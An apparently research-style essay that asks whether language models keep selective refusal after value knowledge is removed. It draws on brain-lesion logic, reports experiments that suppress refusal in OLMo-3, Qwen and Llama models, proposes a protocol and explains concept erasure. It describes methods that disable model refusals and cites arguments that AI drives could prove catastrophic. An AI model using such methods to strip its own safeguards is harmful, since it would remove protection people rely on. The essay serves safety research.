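# Whether value-consistent behavior can survive the removal of value knowledge from an AI model

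## The missing half of the double dissociation

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn such models into chat assistants with further training, part of which teaches them to decline harmful requests. The finished assistant's value knowledge is easily confused with its value-consistent behavior. Value knowledge is whatever the model represents about what people consider harmful, wrong, fair or good, and why. Value-consistent behavior is conduct that fits those values, whatever causes it, such as refusing to help with a crime.

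Experiments have shown that a model can lose value-consistent behavior and keep its knowledge of the values. Nobody appears to have published the opposite experiment in full, which would thoroughly remove the knowledge and then test whether the behavior survives across a wide range of situations. The framework for interpreting such experiments comes from the study of brain injury, where researchers have argued for seventy years over what follows when a patient loses one ability and keeps another.

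### One patient is not enough

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed damage to the temporal lobes, the regions at the sides of the brain, which makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. A patient with this damage who can still tell things apart by touch doesn't prove that the temporal lobes serve sight and not touch. Teuber warned, in a passage that Davies (2010) examines closely in *Double Dissociation*, that both abilities might depend on the same tissue and sight might be the more fragile one. He wanted a second patient, injured somewhere else, with touch impaired and sight spared. He called the two findings together a double dissociation, in which each ability can be lost while the other remains.

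One of the two findings alone doesn't show that two abilities depend on different mechanisms. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) observes that plenty of people can walk but not run, yet nobody infers that walking and running use different parts of the body. Running just needs more from the same legs and lungs. By contrast, a broken leg impairs running but not throwing, and a broken arm does the reverse, so it is reasonable to think that running and throwing depend on different parts of the body.

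Memory research has a famous pair of patients. After surgeons removed parts of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes, he could not commit new events to long-term memory. His short-term memory was fine, and he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which new material reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. On this theory, long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus something more, which H.M. had lost.

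Then came K.F., who had suffered a severe head injury. Given two digits, K.F. could recall only the first, yet he learned new material for the long term at a normal rate. On the leading theory there should be no such person. When the psychologist Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her it was theoretically impossible. K.F. pushed the field towards theories with a second route into long-term memory, which H.M. could never have done alone. (Even a complete pair is evidence and not proof. Davies describes the reasoning as inference to the best explanation, and Chater and Ganis give an example of a small electrical circuit whose breakdowns suggest components that it does not have.)

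### What there is to damage in a model

Researchers within the field have made the comparison with brain injury themselves. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) delete small parts of language models to see which abilities disappear. They liken this to lesion studies and cite the original papers on both H.M. and K.F.

They delete weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A model such as OLMo-3-7B has about seven billion weights, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights as it processes a particular text, so they change with every sentence. OLMo-3-7B has 32 successive layers, and each layer produces a list of 4,096 activations for every word or fragment of a word. Each list can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.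 The line between the average point for many harmful requests and the average point for many harmless ones gives a harm direction, along which the two kinds of request separate.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property off a model's activations, such as whether a story has moral content. When a probe succeeds, the information is present in the model, but probes cannot show whether the model uses it.

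During pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and acquires most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behavior with example answers to imitate and rewards for better responses. The research institute Ai2 has released versions of OLMo-3 from many points in training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used these versions to track how the directions that carry moral content develop. It compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. After only 1,000 steps of pretraining, the moral directions had a similarity of 0.869 to their fully trained form, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. Post-training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and they stayed stable afterward. The direction associated with refusing was largely new, with a similarity of 0.155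 to its counterpart in the pretrained model.

So this model acquired moral knowledge first and refusal later. The main question is how far refusal still depends on that knowledge.

### Four possible cases

Value knowledge can be kept or lost, and so can value-consistent behavior, which gives four combinations.

| | Behavior kept | Behavior lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge kept** | An ordinary assistant, which calls theft wrong and declines to help with it | OLMo-3-7B with its refusals suppressed |
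| **Knowledge lost** | The reverse direction, which no one has tested thoroughly | Conduct collapses along with the knowledge |

The case at the top right comes from the same work on OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson suppressed refusal inside the model and measured conduct and judgment separately. The refusal rate on a set of borderline and harmful requests fell from 0.25 to 0.00. Moral judgment, measured with 48 forced-choice scenarios, hardly changed. The two scores, 0.73 and 0.75, differed by one scenario.

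The model refused only a quarter of such requests to begin with, so this result would be weak evidence on its own. But on a separate set of harmful requests, where refusal started higher, it fell from 0.575 to 0.000 while judgment accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.79. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another developer, went from refusing every harmful request to refusing none. Its judgment accuracy fell from 0.875 to 0.812, no more than it did under random interference of the same size.

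Llama-3.1-8B did not follow the pattern. The intervention only halved its refusal rate, from 0.900 to 0.475, and its judgment accuracy also fell, from 0.75 to 0.604, possibly because different models draw on different moral information when they refuse. At half strength, the intervention had already lowered judgment accuracy by 0.083, or four scenarios out of 48, while the refusal rate stayed at 0.90. Losing four scenarios on one test is far from losing value knowledge, so this result does not supply the missing half of the dissociation, but it is a hint that the missing half is possible.

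OLMo-3, like H.M., supplies only one half of a double dissociation. It kept its knowledge of right and wrong but lost the behavior, and two accounts could explain that result. Behaving well may require the knowledge plus something more, such as a disposition to act on it, and OLMo-3 may have lost only that additional part. Or choosing an answer to a moral scenario may simply be a more robust skill than refusing. Neither account allows good behavior to survive without the knowledge. The evidence against them would be a counterpart to K.F., a model that no longer knows what harm is but still behaves as if it did.

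### What it means to lose the knowledge

"Value knowledge" covers several things, and a procedure that removes one may leave the others untouched. For example, a user might ask for help with a plan to embezzle money from an employer without getting caught. Reblitz-Richardson pairs this request with a harmless one, in which the user wants to handle the employer's money honestly and keep clean records.

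At the least, the model may have a harm cue, a simple internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests without any account of why they differ. Such a signal can be very sharp even without that account. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found one that separated the two kinds of request by about five standard deviations.

A harm judgment is more demanding. The model has to say, when asked directly, that helping with the embezzlement would be harmful. The 48 scenarios tested something like this. A model could still answer correctly with quite shallow knowledge, because it could have learned little more than that "embezzle" is a bad word.

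A model can also understand why embezzlement is harmful. The money belongs to someone else, the employer has trusted the employee with it, and other people may lose their wages if it disappears. A model that understands this should be able to judge requests correctly when their surface details change. It should see the problem when a request describes the same scheme in bland accounting language, and see no problem when a bookkeeper asks how embezzlers usually hide their tracks so that she can catch one.

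These grades matter a great deal for the reverse direction. If a researcher removes a model's understanding of why theft is wrong and the model still refuses to help someone steal, a surviving harm cue may fully explain the refusals. The researcher could fairly report that the conduct survived the loss of understanding, but would overstate the result by saying it survived the loss of value knowledge. This mistake is easy to make because a model's inability to explain itself is much more noticeable than a signal in its activations.

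Conduct needs a similar check. Refusing the embezzlement request is little evidence of value-consistent behavior if the model now also refuses the request about clean records. The model must still respond differently to harmful and harmless cases. This is a practical concern because the models that Orgad and colleagues altered became more cautious in general and refused more harmless questions about personal finance.

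### Conduct is not motive

Value motivation is a disposition to let what one recognizes as harmful or good decide what one does. A single refusal doesn't show whether a model has it, just as a bookkeeper who leaves the money alone may be honest or only frightened. The refusal might come from a habit that certain words trigger, or even from incapacity. Orgad and colleagues removed between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of a model's weights, chosen because they supported writing harmful responses. The model could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks. But even when the researchers also blocked it from refusing, it often answered harmful requests with only incoherent text, a failure to help that is not evidence of value motivation.

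A good motive can also be present when conduct is bad. Someone who would never knowingly hurt a guest may serve a cake with nuts without knowing the guest is allergic. Similarly, a model that has lost the ability to recognize harm could still be disposed to avoid it, so a collapse of good conduct would not by itself show that the model had never had that disposition.

### Knowing without caring

The empty cell bears on an old dispute about AI. One view, often summed up as "the genie knows but doesn't care," is that an AI could understand human values perfectly well and be motivated by something else entirely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems strange drives that happen to produce rewarded behavior in training, and that these drives will lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems.

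The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, grants that a system can know what "harmlessness" means without being motivated by it, but he thinks the knowledge still helps. Natural selection could not have made humans directly motivated by genetic fitness, because until recently humans had no concept of it. A language model acquires concepts like helpfulness and honesty very early in training, and Carlsmith thinks this makes them more likely to end up structuring its motivations.

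The OLMo-3 result supports the part that both sides accept, that knowledge does not guarantee conduct. Because it took deliberate interference to produce, it is little evidence of how closely ordinary training ties the two together. Removing value knowledge and checking whether the behavior survives would bear more directly on the dispute. If human concepts structure a model's motives, removing those concepts should disturb its behavior. If the model still refuses much as before, its refusals depended on something else, and the good behavior of today's assistants is weaker evidence that they have acquired human values. Carlsmith might not be very alarmed by that. He argues that safe motives need not be human-like as long as they produce safe behavior on the dangerous inputs an AI actually meets, much as an image classifier can be reliable enough for real use although it makes mistakes no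 person would make.

How reassuring this is depends on how well a model can behave without the knowledge. Brain damage left a patient known as D.F. unable to report the angle of a slot in front of her; her answers had little or no relation to it. Yet when she reached out to post a card through the slot, Milner (2017) reports in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, her hand began turning to the correct angle as soon as it moved. But her actions were impaired in other tests. She shaped her grip to fit an object in view, but two seconds after the object was removed, her grip no longer fit it at all. When she tried to put a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time, and her errors were nearly always off by a right angle, as though she could use one edge of the shape but not combine two. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in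 Visual Periphery*, report that she also had trouble with targets away from the center of her vision. Similarly, a model that has lost any understanding of theft but still refuses a plainly worded request for help with embezzlement may fail to refuse the same request when it is phrased in bland accounting terms.

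## What survival or collapse would show

The missing experiment may seem pointless because its result looks obvious. A model that refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones needs some way to tell them apart. Without one, it can't treat them differently, so by this reasoning its good conduct must collapse when the knowledge is removed.

This argument is sound, but it covers only a complete loss, and it leaves open what a collapse would mean.

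### The information a refusal needs

Let H be whether a request is harmful, X everything the model retains about the request, and B what the model does in response. The mutual information between harm and behavior, written I(H;B), measures in bits how much knowing one helps in guessing the other. It is zero when they are unrelated. It is one bit when half of all requests are harmful and the behavior reveals perfectly which half. The model has no access to H except through X, so

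I(H;B) ≤ I(H;X)

Processing can lose information about harm but cannot create any. (Information theorists know this as the data processing inequality.)

Suppose a model sees equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and refuses 95 percent of the harmful ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Its behavior carries about 0.71 bits of information about harm. If a researcher removes every trace of H from X, the right side of the inequality becomes zero, so the left side must be zero too, and the model must refuse harmful and harmless requests at the same rate. The inequality doesn't determine that rate, which could be 50 percent or 95 percent. If it were 95 percent, someone who tested the model only on harmful requests would wrongly conclude that its good conduct had survived.

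*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) already reports a result very close to 95/95. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, run with only a quarter of its layers, refused 95.3 percent of harmful requests and 99.4 percent of harmless ones, counting only coherent answers. It also solved none of 120 school math problems. The paper measures selective behavior by the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. The gap was 0.750 for the complete model and -0.041 for the cut-down one.

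The inequality can also be used to infer from a model's refusals how well it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. If the refusal gap is D, the refusals classify requests correctly (1 + D)/2 of the time, averaged over harmful and harmless requests. A gap of 0.90 means 95 percent accuracy. So if researchers report that no probe can find harm in a model, but the gap is still 0.90, the probes have missed information about harm. Conversely, if the only remaining cue is right 80 percent of the time on both kinds of request, the gap cannot exceed 0.60.

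But X has to include everything, which makes a complete loss much harder to arrange than it sounds. Erasing harm from one layer achieves little if later layers can recover it from the words of the request, since those words are what make the request harmful. A model that can still read "embezzle" and connect it with taking money has some information about H, whatever the researcher has done to its concept of wrongdoing. Removing all such information would probably leave the model barely able to read.

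So the obvious answer settles a case that will rarely arise. It also doesn't apply when good conduct doesn't require sorting requests, as with a model that is polite to everyone. It is still unclear whether behavior that does depend on sorting requests can survive on a cue too simple to count as value knowledge.

### Four causal structures

Imagine that the removal has worked as well as it can, and the model now helps with the embezzlement plan. Why?

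Recognition, motive and action may form a chain. The intact model recognizes the plan as harmful, is disposed to avoid harm, and therefore declines. Without the recognition, the disposition would remain, but nothing would trigger it.

Or judging the plan wrong and being moved against it may be a single state, with no separate disposition that the judgment informs. Removing the judgment would then also remove the motive.

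The least interesting possibility is that the procedure has damaged the model so broadly that it does many things badly, including refusing.

A collapse is consistent with all of these structures, so it cannot prove that knowledge and motivation are one thing. Only a structure with parallel routes clearly predicts survival. In such a structure, the model's judgments depend on one internal signal and its refusals on another, so a researcher can remove the first signal and leave the refusals as selective as before. The refusals could still collapse if the procedure happens to damage both signals. Davies describes the same problem in brain injury, where one wound can destroy two separate components because they are next to each other.

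Geometry inside a model gives limited support to parallel routes. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model and found that harmful and harmless requests separate weakly in the middle layers, most strongly at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal is nearly at right angles to that harm direction in every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10, and it grows from a size of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Recognizing harm and writing a refusal are clearly different events in this model. But a chain in which intermediate layers translate the first into the second would look the same, because the angle between two directions doesn't show whether one causes the other.

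### What the known half rules out

As the previous section described, OLMo-3 lost all its refusals but kept its moral judgments. This is evidence against the view that judging an act wrong is the same as being motivated not to do it, because the judgments should then have disappeared along with the refusals. General damage to the model doesn't explain the result either, since it would have weakened both.

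Azizi and colleagues found the same pattern without deleting anything. They studied models that pass their activations through the same block of weights several times. Each pass is called a loop, and the operator can choose fewer loops to save money. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking normally runs four loops. With two, it still solved 69.2 percent of the math problems, down from 77.5 percent, but the share of harmful requests it gave real help with rose from 3.8 to 20.5 percent. With one, it kept 96 percent of its internal ability to separate harmful from harmless requests but only 16 percent of its refusal gap.

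Llama-3.1-8B is the difficult case because its moral judgment fell along with its refusals. Reblitz-Richardson could not attribute the fall to general damage, since random interference of the same size left judgment almost unchanged. In this model, whatever supports refusal also partly supports judgment. This overlap is far from a fused state, but it means the answer may differ between models.

For most of the models tested, the chain and parallel routes remain possible explanations. Both allow knowledge without good conduct, so more experiments of the same kind will not separate them. Their predictions differ when value knowledge is removed, with the chain predicting that good conduct will collapse and parallel routes predicting that it will survive.

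Before any intervention, OLMo-3 shows little sign that recognizing the moral content of a request leads it to refuse. If recognition led to refusal, the model should comply less often with borderline requests when it recognizes their moral content. It complied 77 percent of the time when it recognized the moral content and 73 percent when it didn't. This is weak evidence, because OLMo-3 rarely refuses.

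### Belief, desire and the amoralist

Philosophers have long argued over these structures in people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, holds that a belief never moves anyone without a desire. One argument for the theory is that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. A belief has to match the world, while a desire is for the world to match it. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge should give up the belief on finding none, but someone who wants milk there has no reason to stop wanting it. Humeans doubt that one state could have both directions of fit.

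Anti-Humeans reply that believing an act is right can move a person to act, either directly or by producing a desire. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, mentions a further position, that moral judgments are a third kind of attitude, the fused state, which shares features of belief and desire.

In the Humean version of the chain, a desire to avoid harm and a belief that a plan is harmful together produce a refusal. Without the belief, the desire would not lead to the refusal. Anti-Humeans also expect a collapse, because they think the belief itself motivated the refusal. So if removing value knowledge made value-consistent behavior collapse, the result would not settle the dispute between the two theories.

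A related dispute is over moral internalism, the claim that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being moved at least a little against it. Externalists think this connection is common but not necessary. They point to the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgments and is indifferent to them. Internalists usually answer that the amoralist uses "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong.

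A model with its refusals suppressed looks like an amoralist, and the internalist can reply in both cases that no real moral judgment is being made. The reply is even stronger here because this report defines value knowledge as knowledge of what people consider wrong. OLMo-3 can have plenty of that knowledge without ever having made a moral judgment in the internalist's sense. Its behavior therefore rules out a fused state only for judgment as the 48 scenarios measured it, and does not refute internalism.

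The human evidence has run into the same difficulty. The philosopher Adina Roskies argued that patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, in the front of the brain, are counterexamples to internalism. They reason normally about moral questions but often fail to act accordingly, and they lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged material. Critics answered that the patients lack real moral concepts, that they use moral words only to report what others call right or wrong, or that they are in fact motivated by their moral judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the existing research comes nowhere near settling the matter.

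Internalism is the claim that moral judgment brings motivation. It is also compatible with good motives that arise without such judgment, as when Huckleberry Finn shields a runaway slave while believing he is doing wrong. A model that behaved well after losing its value knowledge would count against the idea that good conduct requires moral judgment, but not against internalism.

A dispute between the philosophers Michael Smith and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir about what motivates good people bears on the experiment. Smith objects that externalists must explain good people's motivation by a general desire to do whatever is right. He thinks good people care directly about justice or their friends' welfare, and he calls caring only about rightness "a fetish or moral vice." Svavarsdóttir replies that people may at first want to help someone because they want to be moral, and later want to help even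 without that motive.

A model could be built with avoiding whatever counts as harmful as its only motive, and it would then need the concept of harm for every good thing it does. But a model could also be built to care directly about whether employees get their wages. It could lose the concept of wrongdoing and still refuse to help an embezzler, as long as it understood who would go unpaid. Good conduct that survived such a narrow removal might therefore reflect unusually good motives rather than habit. To rule out good motives as the explanation, the removal would have to take away both the judgment that embezzlement is wrong and the understanding of why it hurts people.

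### How a double dissociation can mislead

A model that lost its value knowledge but kept its value-consistent behavior would, together with OLMo-3, complete the double dissociation. Psychologists have learned over decades that little may follow from such a result.

Shallice (2011) warns in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* of artifacts that arise because some tasks need more resources than others. Suppose judgment withstands mild damage and then fails abruptly, while selective refusal declines steadily. A lightly damaged model might score 90 on judgment and 60 on refusal, and a heavily damaged one 10 and 25. Each model is better at a different task, so they look like a double dissociation, but the difference could come from the amount of damage alone. The remedy, which Davies takes from Shallice, is to compare the two patients, or here the two models, on the same task.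 One must score higher than the other on judgment and lower on refusal. In this example, the heavily damaged model scores lower on both.

*Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) objected that a single process can produce even a double dissociation, and proposed looking for a reversed association instead. *Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij) defines this as two scores moving together between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. For instance, general damage might lower both judgment and selective refusal, while a model stripped of knowledge might judge worse but refuse better than a model stripped of refusal. A single underlying quantity can't produce both patterns, provided that each score either only rises or only falls as the quantity increases.

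Raw refusal rates can break that condition. The complete Qwen3-1.7B refused 80.3 percent of harmful requests. With half its layers it refused 93.8 percent, while its math score fell from 73.3 percent to 0.8. Judged by refusals of harmful requests alone, the model seems to have grown more principled as its mind was failing. The refusal gap tells a more believable story, falling from 0.750 to -0.046, so any attempt to use Dunn and Kirsner's method on language models should use the gap. (Even a genuine reversed association shows only that there are at least two processes. Kadlec and van Rooij construct a case in which one process completely determines the other and the pattern still appears.)

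The best-known warning against inferring separate modules from selective impairments comes from a neural network that the psychologist David Plaut described in 1995. The network read written words and produced their meanings, using feedforward connections for a first approximation and recurrent connections to refine it. Removing 20 percent of the feedforward connections badly impaired its performance on abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70 percent of the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more. A neuropsychologist would have inferred one module for each kind of word, but the network had no such modules. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and relied less on the feedforward ones.

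Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, obtained the effect in a simpler network, with one set of units for spelling and one for meaning. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and cut connections at random. When they cut the connections from spelling to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones. But at every level of damage, some copies did worse on concrete words, even though the type and location of the damage were the same.

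Chance alone can produce an apparent dissociation if there are enough attempts. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent dissociations in a single network are just the tails of a bell curve. Davies reports a later study in which Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow damaged copies of one network in 13,720 random ways. By a strict standard, 126 of the damaged copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one did the reverse.

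These figures are less damaging to the method than the title suggests. Davies uses them to estimate that such a pair would arise by chance about 1.3 times in a million, so a double dissociation from two randomly chosen patients would still be good evidence. It would not be good evidence if someone had searched through thousands of damaged networks to find one that showed the desired pattern. Such a search is tempting with language models, because a researcher can try a new deletion every few minutes. The researcher should therefore choose the deletion by its effect on knowledge, and commit to it before looking at the model's behavior.

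A language model is much more like Plaut's network than a diagram of boxes and arrows, so even a clean double dissociation wouldn't establish that it has one module for values and another for motives. This may not matter much for safety, because one can observe directly whether a model behaves well without the knowledge, whatever its internal layout. A single case can also be informative. Chater, who doubts that double dissociation reliably reveals structure, points out that patients who can read whole words but not made-up ones are already a problem for some network models of reading. A well-controlled case of survival would be the same sort of problem for the chain.

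### Telling the model what it cannot recognize

If the model's conduct collapses, a restoration test can help explain why. The researcher attaches an accurate note to every request, stating whether the request is harmful, and checks whether selective refusals return. In terms of the inequality, the note puts the missing information back into X, so the model could again refuse selectively.

If it does, the removal left its disposition to avoid harm in place, and all it lacked was information, like the host who didn't know about the guest's allergy. If it doesn't, and its other abilities are in good order, then the disposition probably went with the knowledge, as one would expect from a fused state. (A successful restoration would not vindicate Hume. An anti-Humean can say that the note restored the belief and the belief did the rest.)

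The test is flawed because the altered model has to interpret the note as well as the request. A model that has lost the concept of harm may be unable to understand a note containing the word "harmful," in which case a failed restoration is not evidence about its motives. Researchers could teach the intact model an arbitrary mark for harmful requests, then check that the model can still read the mark after the removal. Alternatively, the note could describe concrete consequences, such as employees losing their wages. This would also help detect a model that cares about the employees but not about harm in the abstract.

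The opposite problem is that a model might obey any official-looking note as an order to refuse. Text supplied from outside can strongly influence a model; GPT-OSS-20B's refusals, for example, change with the reasoning it is given. Some notes should therefore carry an irrelevant warning, such as that the request is unusually long. If the model refuses those requests too, it is reacting to being warned, whatever the warning says. The researcher should also try the notes on a model that never had safety training, to see how often the notes alone cause refusals.

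Existing work has restored other parts of the sequence. When Azizi and colleagues added back a direction associated with refusing in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking running a single loop, the refusal gap rose from -0.170 to +0.220. But that model could already recognize harm, so they restored only the response. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* came closer by adding the harm direction itself at layer 10, but the effect died out before it reached the model's output. Refusal may not use that signal, or adding it once at a single layer may be too weak.

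### A full protocol

A convincing experiment would start by proving that the knowledge is gone. Probes alone are not enough, since a simple classifier can miss information the model can still use. The model should also fail direct questions about whether acts are harmful, even when they are reworded. The refusal gap is a final check, because a large gap means that something inside the model still sorts requests correctly.

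As a control, the researcher next uses the same method to do an equal amount of unrelated damage, perhaps by removing knowledge of cooking. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied a form of unlearning (further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge) that pushes activations along a chosen vector. When that vector was related to refusal, the models could be made to refuse harmless instructions or to stop refusing harmful ones, depending on how the method used it. A random vector had only a marginal effect. A random control can therefore show little change even when the ethical removal alters refusal directly, rather than through the loss of knowledge. To detect this, the researcher needs to remove another meaningful concept for comparison and check how far the ethical removal overlaps with the refusal direction.

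The harmless requests should match the harmful ones in topic, so that a model can't tell them apart by subject matter alone. Azizi and colleagues took some of their harmless requests from a set matched this way. They also discarded garbled answers before scoring, since a garbled answer is neither help nor a refusal.

Refusal is one heavily trained habit, so the experiment has to test other behaviors too. These include whether the model mentions that a customer has been overcharged when nobody asked, reports a failed test honestly when a lie would finish the job, and warns someone who innocently asks about two medicines that are dangerous together. A model might keep its refusals and lose these other behaviors, or the reverse. The restoration test comes last and includes notes for these situations too.

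| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Conduct falls, and falls as much after unrelated damage | General damage, which is no evidence about values |
| The model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often | Selective refusal is gone, and only a general tendency to refuse or comply remains |
| Conduct collapses, and accurate notes bring it back | The disposition to avoid harm outlasted the knowledge |
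| Conduct collapses, and notes the model can read do not help | The removal took the disposition too, as a fused state predicts |
| Selective refusal survives for plain wording only | A harm cue was enough for the refusals |
| Selective conduct survives rewording and extends beyond refusal | Either the knowledge is still there, or a very good substitute for it is |

The last result would be the most striking and the hardest to interpret. By the inequality, something in such a model must still track harm. The better it handles bland accounting language and unfamiliar situations, the less reason there is to deny that it is value knowledge, and the more reason there is to doubt that the removal worked. The best evidence that the behavior had survived a real removal would be a gap between what the model does and what it can judge. D.F. showed a similar gap by turning the card to the correct angle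 while unable to report the angle of the slot. A model would show it by reliably declining the disguised embezzlement scheme and helping the honest bookkeeper, yet doing no better than chance when asked which of the two was doing something wrong.

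## Erasing the concept of harm from a model's activations

Concept erasure is the least invasive way to remove a concept from a model because it edits the model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. After one layer produces its list of numbers, the researcher changes the list so that it no longer shows whether the request is harmful, and the next layer works from the changed list. The best-known method has a mathematical guarantee, but the experiment that comes closest to testing refusals without a harm signal used a rougher edit that the guarantee doesn't cover.

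### What a linear classifier needs

A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at detecting harmful requests if and only if the average activations over all harmful requests equal those over all harmless ones.

Half of the proof is simple. The score is linear, so its average over the harmful requests equals the score of their mean. If the harmless requests have the same mean, both classes get the same average score, whatever the weights. Scores may still vary between requests, but this variation cannot lower the average penalty for errors if the penalty is convex, meaning it never grows more slowly as errors get larger. The other half shows that if the means differ, some classifier has an advantage.

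Setting every activation to zero would make the means equal, and would also destroy the model. The method that *LEACE* introduces, least-squares concept erasure, moves the activations as little as possible on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Here x is the list of activations for one request, r(x) is the edited list, and E[x] is the average over all requests. The matrix W whitens the activations, which means it rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part along the line joining the two class means in the whitened space. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

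### A worked example

In a toy example, a model has only two activations and receives four requests. The two harmful requests produce activations of (2, 1) and (0, −1), with mean (1, 0). The two harmless ones produce (0, 1) and (−2, −1), with mean (−1, 0). A linear classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives 1 for both harmful requests and −1 for both harmless ones.

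With two classes, the formula moves every point parallel to the difference between the class means, which is (2, 0). The distance depends on how the two activations vary together. Here both activations have mean zero, the first has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The formula therefore subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first activation and leaves the second unchanged, so r(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₂).

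| Request | Before | After LEACE | After deleting the classifier's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Harmful | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Harmless | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Harmless | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

After LEACE, both class means are (0, 0). A linear readout a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c gives a + b + c and −a − b + c for the harmful requests and the same two values for the harmless ones, so it cannot separate the two classes. Setting the first number to zero would also have worked, but the average squared change would have been 2 instead of 1.

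The last column shows that deleting the direction (1, −1) doesn't remove the concept, even though that direction separated the classes perfectly. The means still differ, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and a classifier that calls a request harmful when its first number exceeds 1 still gets three out of four right. An edit has to remove the difference between the means, which may point in a very different direction from the best classifier. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the two directions in a small model that sometimes refused questions and sometimes answered them wrongly, and found a cosine similarity of only 0.46. Deleting the classifier's direction in that model would leave about 89 percent of the length of the mean difference.

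Even a correct LEACE edit can leave usable information behind. In the example, the two classes ended up in the same places, but usually only their means coincide. Suppose that along some direction, nine in ten harmful requests score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while nine in ten harmless requests score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both means are zero, so the theorem holds, but labeling every positive score harmful would still be right 90 percent of the time. This is consistent with the theorem because the theorem uses a measure of error that grows with the size of each mistake, and the linear score is far off on the tenth request. Language models apply nonlinear functions in every layer, some of them much like cutoffs, so a later layer could in principle use the remaining information. *LEACE* suggests that linear erasure may be enough in practice, since neural networks seem to encode many features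 along straight lines.

### Readable information may be idle

Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced an older method, iterative nullspace projection, in 2020. It trains a classifier, deletes the classifier's direction, and repeats this on what is left until no classifier works. This eventually corrects the mistake in the last column, but in the example it would also erase all other information about the requests, because the second round would delete the direction (1, 1) and send all four requests to (0, 0).

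A year later, Yanai Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used the method for what they called amnesic probing. They erased grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and checked whether the model became worse at predicting missing words. How easily a probe could read a property poorly predicted how much worse BERT's predictions became without it.

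A model may therefore contain a harm direction that is very easy to read but that its refusals never use. If the refusals continue after a researcher deletes that direction, they may depend on another copy of the same information.

The direction may also capture much less about harm than its name suggests. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study of OLMo-3-7B, Maruyama and Pace computed harm directions at 39 points in training. Near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing, these directions already ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 90 percent of the time. When another model reworded the test requests without changing their meaning, the figure for early versions dropped to between 60 and 80 percent. A nearly untrained network doesn't know that theft is wrong, so the directions must have been picking up particular words, and erasing such a direction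 removes something closer to a word list than to value knowledge.

Erasure is also less accurate than some other methods at measuring how much a concept affects a model. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs of texts that differed in one concept and its consequences, such as a job applicant's race, and recorded how the model's output changed. It then compared several methods of estimating that change. Matching each text with similar ones gave the most accurate estimates, and linear erasure was among the less accurate methods.

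### Separating harm from refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) starts its search for a refusal direction with the same calculation that gives a harm direction, the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. It computes this difference at several layers and token positions, then picks the one that best stops refusals when deleted and best causes them when added. Harm and refusal directions are easy to confuse because a safety-trained assistant refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones, so the difference between the means reflects both recognizing harm and refusing.

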